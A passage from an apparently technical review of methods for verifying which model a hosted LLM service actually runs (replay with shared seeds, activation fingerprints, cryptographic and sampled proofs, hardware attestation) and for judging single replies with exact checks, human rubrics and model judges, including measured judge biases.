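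The main countermeasure has been to make tests look like normal use. The rank test and API-TAIL both work with ordinary prompts, sent once each. API-TAIL doesn't need reference replies to the audited prompts, so an operator with the weights could in principle score replies that its users have already received. The provider would then have no test requests to recognise, although the operator would have to set the threshold using similar prompts. Bruckner argues that a request for a random number can be worded in endless ways, but has not yet tested whether fingerprints survive rewording. A customer who asks for hundreds of random numbers would also stand out.

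Another approach is to accept some help from the provider. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an auditor prepares a secret statistical mark that the provider's system adds to summaries of a model's reasoning. The auditor can later check the mark from the text alone, but the check covers only the summary if a separate process writes the answer.

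The objection is also weaker in practice, because the shadow APIs failed a published test with known questions, and the Kimi vendors had made mistakes that they had no reason to hide. Output-only tests are worth running because they catch errors and careless substitution cheaply. But Cai and colleagues are right about providers that actively try to pass, and against those providers the newer methods mainly make cheating harder.

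### What a pass means

If a test does not reject, the operator has failed to find a difference. How reassuring this is depends on the power of the test against the particular substitution the operator is worried about. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that its provider is sending a tenth of its requests to Qwen3.6-27B, the first substitute in the table. With short replies, API-TAIL has 33% power in that case and a false alarm rate of at most 3.5%. After a pass, the probability is

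0.1 × 0.67 / (0.1 × 0.67 + 0.9 × 0.965) ≈ 7%,

so the audit has changed very little. If the worry was instead that a quarter of the requests were going to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, against which the power is 98%, the same pass lowers the probability from 10% to about 0.2%.

When a test finds no substitution, the operator should therefore record which substitute model it could have detected, at what share of requests and with what statistical power. "No sign of substitution" is too vague to be useful later. The result also applies only to the kinds of prompt tested, the account that sent them and the days the test ran.

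## Checking that an output came from the stated computation

Tests that use only a service's replies compare them with what the model usually writes. An operator with the model's weights, or some help from the provider, can check more directly whether the stated computation produced a given text. The operator can replay the text through a trusted copy of the model, compare fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, verify a cryptographic proof, or rely on a chip that reports which software it runs. These methods differ widely in the resources they require and in whom the operator has to trust.

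### Replaying a text with a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues call their replay method Token-DiFR. The operator and the provider agree on a sampling seed before the provider generates the reply. The operator then feeds the request and the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the logits at every position. Because the seed fixes the random number gᵢ that the sampler adds to each token's logit, the operator can work out which token t̂ the trusted copy would have picked. The score for the token t* that actually arrived is

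δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T·g[t*]),

where ℓ stands for the trusted copy's logits and T for the temperature. If the two tokens match, δ is 0. At a temperature of zero the random numbers drop out, leaving the logit gap already described for greedy decoding.

In this made-up example, T is 1 and the model has to choose a day of the week:

| Token | Trusted logit | Random number | Trusted sum | Same model with rounding noise | Wrong model |
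|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 5.24 | 3.30 |
| Tuesday | 4.20 | 1.00 | 5.20 | 5.25 | 3.50 |
| Friday | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 4.70 |

The trusted copy picks Monday. An honest provider whose rounding differs slightly sends Tuesday, and δ is 5.30 − 5.20 = 0.10. A provider running the wrong model sends Friday, and δ is 5.30 − 1.20 = 4.10. If the sampling settings rule out the received token, δ is infinite, so Karvonen and colleagues cap the scores to keep a few extreme values from outweighing the rest.

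One token is rarely enough to show whether an output came from the stated computation, because a wrong model often picks the right token. In the experiments, 4-bit copies of three models picked the same token as the originals at 92% or 93% of positions. A provider using the wrong seed matched at 76% to 85% of positions, since much of any text is nearly predetermined. The operator therefore averages δ over hundreds or thousands of tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

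To set the threshold, the operator needs a calibration set of texts that the stated computation produced on trusted hardware. A simpler option is to choose a small deviation the operator will tolerate, such as storing the model's cached intermediate results in 8 bits, and flag any output that scores worse.

### How much replay can detect

Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens match between an honest provider and the checker, and that 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen batch from the faulty system scores higher than a randomly chosen honest batch, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An operator who runs the check every day also needs few false alarms. When the researchers counted only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches, the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three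 models, was 0.79 at 100 tokens, 0.977 at 300, and 1.0 at 1,000 (a few pages of text).

Smaller deviations take more text to detect. Detecting an 8-bit cache on the same model required between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens. A check that needs this much text applies to a whole batch of replies and can't establish that any one of them was genuine.

The method is weaker when the provider and the operator use different hardware or software, although this made almost no difference for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest runs matched at about 99.9% of positions on identical H200 GPUs, at 97% when the provider used an A100, and at 95% when it used the HuggingFace software instead of vLLM. The claim that over 98% of positions match therefore doesn't hold for every honest setup. The HuggingFace run's average gap was 0.06, slightly larger than the 4-bit copy's 0.05. Karvonen and colleagues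 could still tell the two apart, probably because the 4-bit copy was about five times as likely to choose tokens that the settings rule out.

A check calibrated on several kinds of hardware has to tolerate all of this variation. With A100 and H200 runs pooled, the check on Qwen3-30B-A3B could no longer detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens. It also missed a simulated bug that made the sampler choose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time, although a different average that counts only the largest gaps did detect it. Once the researchers added the HuggingFace runs to the pool, the 8-bit cache also became hard to detect. Replay works best when the operator matches the provider's hardware and serving software and computes several averages from the same scores.

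The shared seed makes the check much harder to fool. Without it, the operator can only measure how improbable the text is, on average, under the trusted copy. A provider running a 4-bit copy can adjust its temperature until that average looks right, which reduced detection almost to chance in the researchers' test. Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit copy, because matching the average does not reproduce the particular tokens that the trusted copy would generate with that seed.

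Many APIs don't let customers set a seed with a known sampling procedure, but customers can send requests at a temperature of zero if the API accepts them. Karvonen and colleagues did this in November 2025 with five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts and about half a million output tokens for each. Groq's score was close to that of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's was close to that of an 8-bit copy, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template for formatting conversations, with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence. In those two cases the check detected a real difference in the specification, but not necessarily one that made the answers worse.

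A dishonest provider could serve the right model only for requests at a temperature of zero. Replay also requires the model's weights, so the company that owns a closed model can use it on its own traffic, but customers can't. Karvonen and colleagues did not test replay on speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. They propose an extension for this case, but it would require the server to record how it arrived at each token.

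### Fingerprints of the internal calculation

Tokens are a coarse signal because different computations often produce the same token. A model's intermediate numbers, called activations, differ even when the token is the same. A large model typically produces 4,096 or more activations per token at each layer, far too many to send with every reply, so the provider sends a compressed fingerprint of them. The operator runs the text through its own copy of the model and compares the result with the fingerprint.

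TOPLOC, an earlier method that Karvonen and colleagues describe and test, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final layer and encodes them as a polynomial. According to Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, this takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Activation-DiFR, the alternative from Karvonen and colleagues, multiplies the list of activations a by a random matrix P that both sides generate from a shared seed. The result, f = P·a, may have as few as one or two numbers. The operator computes f̂ from its own activations and measures the distance

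d = ‖f − f̂‖.

Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so activations that are far apart usually have fingerprints that are far apart.

Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, while Token-DiFR needed 300. With at most 1% false alarms, two tokens gave 0.985 and four gave 1.0. Activation-DiFR needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Different hardware again increased the data needed. To detect an 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token when both sides used H200s and 7.25 when the provider used A100s. TOPLOC needed 0.56 and 32 bytes per token, respectively.

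A matching fingerprint shows that the stated model could have processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider can have a small, cheap model write the reply, run the finished reply through the stated model once, and send the activations from that run, which will match. In experiments, Activation-DiFR did no better than chance at detecting that the provider had sampled with the wrong seed, at a false alarm rate of 1%, because the activations for a given text don't depend on how anyone chose its tokens.

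A model processes finished text much faster than it generates text, so a provider could generate an output with a cheap enough substitute, run the correct model over it, and send perfect fingerprints while cutting its computing costs by more than half. Karvonen and colleagues reply that such a provider saves nothing because it still has to run the correct model, but this doesn't account for the difference in speed. They recommend combining fingerprints with Token-DiFR, which checks the choice of tokens and so detects the substitution.

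### How a cryptographic proof works

A cryptographic proof lets an operator check a computation without having the weights or repeating the work. The provider, or prover, sends the proof with the reply. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three components that most such proofs for neural networks share.

A commitment reduces a large set of numbers, such as a weight matrix, to a short code. The prover can't change the numbers afterwards without being caught, but can reveal selected values and show that they agree with the code. A provider commits to the weights once per model, and to the intermediate values every time it runs a computation.

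A prover can use the sumcheck protocol to show that a long sum has the stated total, including the sums in the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's computation. For example, the prover could show that f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y adds up to 10 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds up the cases for y and sends what is left as a formula in x, which is 3 + 4x. The checker confirms that x = 0 and x = 1 give 3 and 7, for a total of 10. It then picks a random value for x, say 5, for which the formula gives 23.
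2. The prover sends the formula for x = 5, which is 11 + y. The checker confirms that 11 + 12 = 23 and picks a random value for y, say 7, which gives 18.
3. The checker uses the commitment to confirm that f(5, 7) is indeed 18.

A prover who claimed a total of 11 would have to send a different straight line in the first step. Two different lines share at most one point, so the false line almost certainly gives a wrong value at the checker's random x, and the prover must then defend a false value of f. Each step halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 steps. Real systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so the checker can pick x from a very large range.

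Lookups handle functions that are awkward to express as sums, such as exponentials. The prover and checker agree on a table of valid input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

Together these components prove that the committed weights, applied to this request, produce this output. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights or other private values. Checking the proof typically takes milliseconds to seconds. Producing it takes far more computation than running the model, because the prover must account for every intermediate value using arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for.

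### What complete proofs cost

Early figures made the approach look too slow to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B, and another, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through Llama 2 13B. As Xia and colleagues note, that pass covered 2,048 tokens, so the proof took about 0.39 seconds per token. Karvonen and colleagues also repeat a calculation from TOPLOC that treats the 803 seconds as the time for one token and concludes that proving a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days. That would be true only if the provider proved a complete new pass for every token, whereas newer systems prove the whole finished text at once.

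Proving times have since fallen further. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per parameter and token. zkLLM took 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), while Sable took 0.48 to 0.75 on Qwen2.5-32B, or roughly 15 to 25 milliseconds per token. Part of the gain comes from a faster GPU, and Sable, unlike zkLLM, does not yet hide the weights. FlashProve, which also hides them, took 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter on a much larger mixture-of-experts model.

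The company Attestable reports proving 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100 GPU. This is about 0.6 picoseconds per parameter per token, in line with the other two systems. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable has declared two temporary limits: a window of 16,000 tokens, and matrix multiplications in whole numbers.

The second limit reflects a general weakness. Most of these proofs cover a version of the model rewritten in whole numbers, but providers normally serve models in floating-point arithmetic, in which numbers keep a fixed count of significant digits. The two versions can produce different words. Unless the provider serves the rewritten version, a customer may receive a reply that the proof doesn't cover, and an honest provider may be unable to produce a proof for the reply it sent.

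### Proving a random sample of the computation

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reduces the work of proving by covering only part of the computation. The provider divides the model's calculation into chunks and commits to the numbers passing between them. This "sealing" fixes those numbers before anyone knows which chunks the audit will cover. The provider then proves a random sample of chunks, along with the first and last, which tie the computation to the request and the reply.

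If b of the M other chunks are wrong and the audit draws s of them, the probability of drawing at least one wrong chunk is

p = 1 − C(M − b, s) / C(M, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. Lim and Yong divided Llama 2 70B into 163 chunks and drew three of the 161 between the ends. If one chunk is wrong, the audit has a 3/161 or 1.9% chance of covering it. With 20 draws the chance is 12.4%, and with 20 draws and eight wrong chunks it is 66%. A provider who weighs costs against benefits would be deterred by a 1.9% chance only if the penalty were more than 53.7 times the gain from cheating, and only if every request faced an audit.

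The provider first had to run the whole-number version of the model to obtain the values to be sealed, which took 48,706 seconds. Sealing and proving then took 1,259 seconds, and checking the proof took 46 seconds. In total, one computation on a text of at most eight tokens took 13.9 hours on a machine with 2 TB of memory, not counting 5.4 hours to prepare the model. The method is more practical for small models. On TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, proving seven of 47 chunks took 277 seconds, compared with 1,256 seconds for all of them. Combining twelve short requests in one proof cut the proving time from 99 to about 15 seconds per request, but the requests then share a single random draw, so they aren't twelve independent audits.

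The sample of chunks to check has to be drawn outside the provider's control, after the provider has sealed its commitments. If the provider can derive the sample from its own commitments, it can alter a boundary, see which chunks the new sample contains, and repeat this until the sample misses the fault. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. With the 70B settings, a provider hiding one wrong chunk would succeed on its first attempt 98% of the time.

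The operator also has to trust whoever generates the cryptographic scheme's public parameters, because that party may learn a secret that makes forgery possible. Lim and Yong generated the parameters locally for testing, so a real service would need parameters from a process that no single party controls. Their prototype also does not hide private values. Lim and Yong work for TrueOpen, a company that intends to deploy the protocol, but they are unusually clear about these limits.

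### Proofs for closed models served normally

Song's FlashProve-Next, which comes from a different team than FlashProve, is for customers who have no access to the weights, the system prompt or the hidden reasoning. The provider first publishes a commitment, called the `model_id`, to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. It serves the model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic while added software records intermediate results. Once the reply is finished, the provider commits to the recording and proves that a random sample of the calculation steps and token choices was correct.

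Song avoids the whole-number version by checking each sampled step on its own. The proof recalculates the step from the inputs that the serving software recorded, and accepts the recorded output if it differs from the recalculated one by no more than a guaranteed bound on the rounding error. Since each check starts from recorded values, errors do not build up from one step to the next. In calibration runs on five models, none of about 1.85 million honestly computed matrix-multiplication and routing blocks exceeded its bound.

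The guarantee depends on the provider's software settings. With PyTorch's default setting for 16-bit sums, 2,268 of 3,024 tested rows in certain layers of Qwen3-0.6B exceeded the bound, by up to 31 times. An honest provider using that common setting could not prove its replies until it changed the setting or declared a looser bound.

The proof also allows more cheating than a customer might expect. By default, it establishes only that less than half of the computation, measured by the work involved, is out of bounds and that less than half of the tokens break the sampling rule. A provider could replace 49% of the tokens in every reply and always pass. The threshold is a compromise between strictness and the work of proving. If at least half of the steps are bad, 105 random draws miss all of them with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so a cheating provider has less than one chance in a trillion of passing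 even after 2⁶⁴ attempts. The system makes 105 draws from each of three groups, 315 in all. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require 2,073 draws in all and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

Song chose the default because common ways of saving money affect most of the computation. In tests on Qwen3-0.6B, using either 4-bit or 8-bit weights put 68% of the computation outside the error bounds, and the figure rose to 100% when Song also counted steps that depend on faulty ones. On texts of about 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, a provider that knew exactly which earlier tokens mattered least could still skip 34% to 55% of the computation without exceeding the bounds. Recording one more number for each part of the attention calculation reduces that share to between 19% and 37%.

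Proving one reply from Qwen3-0.6B took about 570 seconds, 103 times as long as generating it, and an ordinary processor checked the proof in 11 seconds. The proof uses 153 draws, which limits a cheating provider's chance of success to about one in a million, and requires the customer to save the provider's commitment before releasing a random seed. A version with 315 draws, which anyone can check without exchanging a seed, took about 1,000 times as long as generation, though that test used older software and a slower GPU. Song has also proved replies from Qwen3-4B, but with only six draws, which gives much weaker protection.

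Song suggests proving about 1% of replies, which would keep the proving work close to the work of serving. This can still be effective if the provider commits to every reply before learning which ones the customer will select. If a provider sends 5% of 10,000 requests to a cheaper model and the customer selects 100 replies at random, the chance of selecting at least one substituted reply is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The other 9,900 replies are not individually proved.

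Song has machine-checked many of the mathematical steps in the security argument, but not the link between the circuit-building software and the formal model, and a proof that the newest version reveals nothing private is still missing. A more basic limit of all proofs about secret weights is that a commitment identifies a set of numbers, not the product a customer believes it is buying. Song and Lim and Yong both cite the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a provider commits to artificially simple weights that satisfy a large model's equations but require very little computation. For open-weight models, the operator can compare the commitment with the published weights. For closed models, the operator can evaluate replies proved under a given `model_id` and then require the same `model_id` later. This check would also detect an undisclosed update behind an unchanged model name.

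### Trusted hardware and rival providers

Hardware attestation replaces the mathematical proof with a signed statement from a chip. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the machine should not be able to read or alter. When the software loads, the chip computes a short code from it, and optionally from the weights, then signs the code with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The operator checks the signature and compares the code with the one for the approved software. The protected software should also sign each reply, because otherwise a provider could show customers a valid signed statement from one machine and answer them from another.

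This hardware protection adds by far the least overhead of any way to check every reply from a closed model. Song cites measurements by Cai and colleagues on an H100, in which protection reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. But the operator has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and trust that the chip can resist attacks that extract secrets from side effects such as timing or power use. Song also notes that the protection works only on particular GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

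Someone also has to check that the approved software does what the provider says it does. A matching code shows only that the chip loaded the expected program, which could still contain a bug or an instruction to send some requests elsewhere. Either the provider publishes the program so that outsiders can inspect it and confirm that it produces the same code, or the operator relies on an auditor who has seen it.

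If several providers can run the same model, an operator can instead send the request to all of them and compare the results. If the results differ, a referee finds the first step at which the providers disagree and recalculates it. Xia and colleagues note that this needs only one honest provider. However, the results have to be reproducible to the last bit, and Song reports that the software for this in one such system, Verde, slows inference on a single GPU by 58% to 98%. The operator also has to pay for every run.

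### The methods compared

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What a pass establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Weights, seed and sampling code | One pass over the text; nothing extra for the provider | A large batch fits the stated model and sampling settings within tolerance | Individual replies; deviations smaller than hardware noise |
| Activation fingerprints | Weights, and fingerprints from the provider | One pass over the text; from under 1 to about 30 bytes per token | The stated model could have processed this text | Which model or person wrote it |
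| Complete cryptographic proof | Commitment and proof | About 0.02 to 0.4 seconds per token for models of 13 to 32 billion parameters | The committed version of the model produces this output | Whether the provider serves that version |
| Lim and Yong's sampled proof | Commitment, proof and an outside random draw | 13.9 hours for one short computation on a 70B model | The selected chunks are correct | All other chunks, 158 of 163 in that test |
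| Song's sampled proof | Commitment and proof | About 100 times generation on a 0.6B model | Less than half of the computation and of the tokens deviate | Deviations below those thresholds |
| Hardware attestation | Signed report and known software | About 3% to 15% of throughput | A genuine chip loaded the approved software | Flaws in the chip or the software |

Replay is the best default for an operator that runs an open-weight model or buys access to one, because it takes little compute and requires at most a seed from the provider. For closed models, attestation is the only method here that already has low enough overhead to apply to every reply. Cryptographic proofs do not require trusting a chip maker, and the compute they need is falling quickly, but the proof systems that also cover ordinary floating-point serving have so far run only on small models.

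### Faithful computations with bad answers

A bad answer can pass all of these checks as easily as a good one. Lim and Yong's first whole-number version of TinyLlama stored the values passed between its layers in only 12 bits and wrote nonsense, matching the original model's output at 5% of positions. A proof of that output would still have been valid, because the committed model did compute it. When they kept about 24 bits for those values, the model wrote normal text, and on a larger test it chose the same next token as the original about 85% of the time. They found both the fault and the improvement by reading and scoring outputs, not from the proofs.

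The surrounding system can also go wrong even when the computation runs as stated. Song excludes two such cases from FlashProve-Next's guarantee: false information returned by an external tool, and a model that cuts its own reasoning short. If a shopping assistant receives last month's price from a database and repeats it accurately, its answer can pass every check in the table and still mislead the customer.

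Integrity checks help an operator keep using earlier measurements of quality. Suppose an operator scores 1,000 replies in March and finds 94% acceptable. If replies in June carry proofs under the same commitment, the operator can rule out the possibility that the March figure is out of date because the model was replaced, and can focus on whether users' requests have changed. It still needs a sound way to decide which of the 1,000 replies were acceptable.

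## Judging the quality of a single output

A verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" doesn't show what was wrong with a reply, and two reviewers can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Scoring each requirement of the application separately is more useful. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) does this for a chatbot that answers questions from a set of documents. It splits "accurate" into three checkable properties: the documents support every factual claim, dates and numbers match the documents, and the chatbot declines to answer when the documents are insufficient.

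### The requirements for one reply

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that answers from the shop's returns policy. Under Section 2, customers can return unopened goods within 30 days of delivery. Under Section 3, they can return opened electronics within 14 days for a refund minus a 15% fee. Under Section 5, customers pay the return postage unless the item is faulty.

On March 20 a customer asks whether she can still return opened headphones that arrived on March 3, and who pays the postage. The assistant replies that she can return opened headphones within 30 days of delivery (section 3), that the shop deducts a 15% fee (section 3), that she pays the postage (section 5), and that her refund will arrive within five working days. In fact, she can't return them, because the 14-day return period ended on March 17. The shop does pay refunds within five working days, but that isn't in the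 policy.

The operator told the assistant to cite a section for every statement and to reply in JSON, a structured text format, with fields for the answer, the cited sections and the assistant's confidence. The assistant reported a confidence of 0.95.

| Requirement | Question for this reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is every statement true? | No, the limit is 14 days |
| Support | Does the policy back every statement? | Only two of the four |
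| Completeness | Does the reply cover both of the customer's questions? | Yes |
| Instruction following | Does every statement cite a section? | No, the refund time has none |
| Format | Is the reply valid JSON with the three fields? | Yes |
| Confidence | Are replies marked 0.95 right 95% of the time? | One reply can't show this |

The support score is the number of claims the source supports divided by the number of claims in the reply, here 2/4 or 50%. It does not measure whether the claims are true. The refund time is true but unsupported, so the customer can't verify it. If the policy document were out of date, a reply could be fully supported and still false. For this reason, *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test for hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by a model), treats support and correctness separately.

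They also point out that the score depends on how the checker divides a reply into claims. If the return period and the fee count as a single claim, the headphones reply scores 1/3 instead of 2/4. The score also gives every claim equal weight, although the wrong return period matters far more to this customer than the missing source for the refund time. An operator should decide in advance which errors are enough on their own to make a reply unacceptable.

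Confidence, by contrast, is judged over many replies, but a scoring rule can still penalise each one. The Brier score is (c − o)², where c is the stated confidence and o is 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one. The headphones reply scores (0.95 − 0)², or about 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1. A correct reply with the same confidence would score 0.0025.

### Exact checks

The most reliable checks compare a reply with a rule a program can apply without judgement. A parser can confirm that the reply is valid JSON, and a check against a schema of required fields and their types can confirm that no required field is missing. In an example from Commey, a model asked to extract an invoice total found the right number but introduced it with "Sure, here is the data" and wrapped it in formatting marks, so the next program could not read it.

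Code can be checked exactly by running it against tests. Similarly, the shop can use a short program to take the delivery date from the order record, add 14 days and compare the result with the reply. This would catch the error in the headphones reply with certainty, as long as the programmer has read the policy correctly and the order record lists the item as an opened electronic product.

A program can also look up citations, though what it catches depends on what it checks. A check for invented sections finds no error, because sections 3 and 5 both exist. A stricter check, which requires every number in a statement to appear in the section it cites, flags the reply because "30" does not appear in section 3. That check would have missed the error if the assistant had cited section 2, which does contain "30". A program can also flag characters that don't belong, such as Thai letters in an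 English reply, which usually point to a fault in the serving software or the model.

Because these checks take very little computation, an operator can run them on every reply and after every change. Commey shows why this is worth doing. He tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 30 questions about supplied sources, using a program to check the replies for citation marks and expected terms. With the original prompt, 26 replies passed, but only 9 passed after he added a set of generic rules. Other prompt changes that spelled out the required output improved the results on a data extraction task. The sample of 30 is small, but the drop is too large to put down to chance.

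### Comparison with known answers

An operator can also write the right answers to a set of questions in advance. Commey recommends 50 to 200 such cases, few enough to run after every change. For short items like a date or an amount, the program can require an exact match. Free text is harder to check because many wordings are correct. Similarity scores such as BERTScore represent the meaning of two texts as numbers and compare them, but they are poor at detecting small differences that determine whether an answer is right. For example, "You can return them within 14 days" and "You can return them within 30 days" differ by one number, but only one is right. According to Commey, BERTScore's correlation with human judgement is roughly 0.4 to 0.6 in published studies, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for model judges.

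Known answers become wrong when the policy changes, so someone has to maintain them. They also cover only prepared questions, so when a customer asks something new, a person or another model usually has to assess the reply.

### Human scoring

A rubric tells reviewers what to look for and how to score it. For the shop, it might say to fail any reply that contradicts the policy, whatever its tone. To find out whether the rubric is clear enough, the operator gives the same replies to two reviewers and measures how often they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

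κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected if each reviewer assigned verdicts at random at their usual rates. Suppose two reviewers each pass 90 of 100 replies and agree on 88. They would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so κ is (0.88 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.33. It is low despite the 88% agreement because each reviewer failed ten replies and they had only four of those in common. Commey reports that people commonly treat a kappa above 0.6 as substantial agreement, and that a value below 0.4 suggests an ambiguous rubric.

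Even trained reviewers often fall short of a kappa of 0.6. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, asked three graduate-level researchers to compare 400 pairs of replies without knowing which models had written them. They excluded one reviewer under quality criteria set beforehand. The other two gave the same verdict (first reply, second reply or tie) on 66.5% of the pairs, a kappa of 0.482. Such open-ended comparisons are probably harder than checking a reply against a written policy, so a team with a good rubric should expect higher agreement.

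Reviewers agree even less about where in a reply an error lies. For 154 replies in which several annotators had marked the false passages, Belikova and Rykov compared each annotator with the majority of the others. The average F1 was 0.65 when measured by the characters marked, and 0.29 when a match required identical start and end points. An operator who asks reviewers to highlight errors should therefore not count every difference in boundaries as a disagreement about quality.

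Reviewers can also give scores instead of pass or fail verdicts. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) averages three human annotations for each turn of 600 e-commerce conversations into one score from 1 to 5. An average is a convenient target for an automatic judge, but it hides disagreement that the separate scores would preserve, since scores of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three scores of 3.

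### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that does the reviewer's work. For the headphones reply, the operator gives the judge the customer's question, the policy, the reply and the rubric. The operator also instructs it to list the statements in the reply, find the part of the policy relevant to each, and give a verdict in a fixed format. A good judge would find the 14 days in section 3 and fail the reply. Most research instead uses pairwise judging, in which the judge is given two replies to the same request and answers A, B or tie.

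*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 400 pairs of replies from MT-Bench, a collection of questions and replies with human preference labels. With a minimal prompt, the judges matched the human label on 58% to 66% of the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best result, 71.0% (kappa 0.549), with a prompt that asked for rubric scores and step-by-step reasoning. It saw each pair in both orders, and the result counted as a tie if the two verdicts differed. This cost about a tenth of a cent per pair. The same procedure raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the human labels from 58.0% to 69.5%, but it made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

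These figures are close to the 66.5% agreement rate between the two human reviewers in the study by Awuni and colleagues. The two samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people would also disagree on some of the apparent judge errors. On 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one reply is clearly better and the other only looks appealing, Soumik's judges scored between 66.5% and 83.5% with the minimal prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 87.0% when asked to reason step by step. Showing each pair in both orders lowered every judge's score on this set because it turned some correct verdicts into ties.

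None of these tests shows how well a judge would apply the shop's policy. To find out, the operator needs people to score a sample of the shop's own replies, and should compare their verdicts with the judge's separately for good and bad replies. If 90 of 100 replies are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the reviewers 90% of the time but misses all 10 bad replies. The operator can later use this comparison to correct its estimated failure rate for the judge's mistakes. It will have to repeat the comparison because Kleinkop and colleagues warn that a judge's agreement with people can fade as the conversations change.

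### Biases of model judges

Soumik measured biases with pairs of replies that deserve a tie. The score is

b = P(judge prefers the reply with the feature) − P(judge prefers the other),

so 0 means no bias and 1 means that the judge always chooses the reply with the feature.

Length affected the five judges differently. In 50 pairs, one reply was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long and with no new facts. Preference scores for the padded reply were +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred the shorter reply. When the shorter reply was instead a truncated copy of the longer one, all five judges chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time.

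Formatting had a larger effect. Four of the judges strongly preferred a reply with headings and bullet points to one with the same content in plain prose, with scores from 0.40 to 0.76. GPT-4o scored 0.10. This preference might have been justified if formatting made the replies easier to read, so Soumik had two people look at 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap is wide. The simplest remedy is to remove formatting before judging, unless formatting is one of the requirements.

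The evidence on position bias is less consistent. Soumik calls it negligible because no judge scored above 0.04, but the test was weak because it compared two identical replies, which a judge can easily see deserve a tie. Awuni and colleagues showed their judges two different replies in both orders, and in 55.4% of cases the judge named a different winner after the swap. Random choices would change the winner only half the time, so the order itself must have influenced the verdicts. Gemma 2 changed its verdict in 78.8% of cases. The judges in this study were older open-weight models run in compressed 4-bit form, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

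Judges also favour models related to themselves. Awuni and colleagues took replies to 194 prompts from four model families, formed all six pairings, showed each pair in both orders, and had a judge from each family decide, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. To separate bias from quality, they compared how much support different judges gave the same replies. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's replies 62.0% support and the other three judges gave them 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for other models would have given 16 points, but Qwen's replies were also the best on average. The effect ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the families and averaged 6.7. Familiarity may explain part of it, because a judge can more easily predict text from its own family, and the effect shrank by 61% once the analysis took this into account.

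An operator that scores one reply at a time avoids position bias, but the judge can still give higher scores to replies that are longer, more formatted or written by a related model. The judges in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and they varied enough that the figures may not hold for newer ones. An operator can test its own judge by taking replies that people have approved, changing "14 days" to "30 days" in some, adding headings or padding to others, and checking which changes affect the verdict.

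### Semantic entropy

When there is no known answer and no trusted judge, the operator can ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The measure is meant to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random seed would have produced a different answer.

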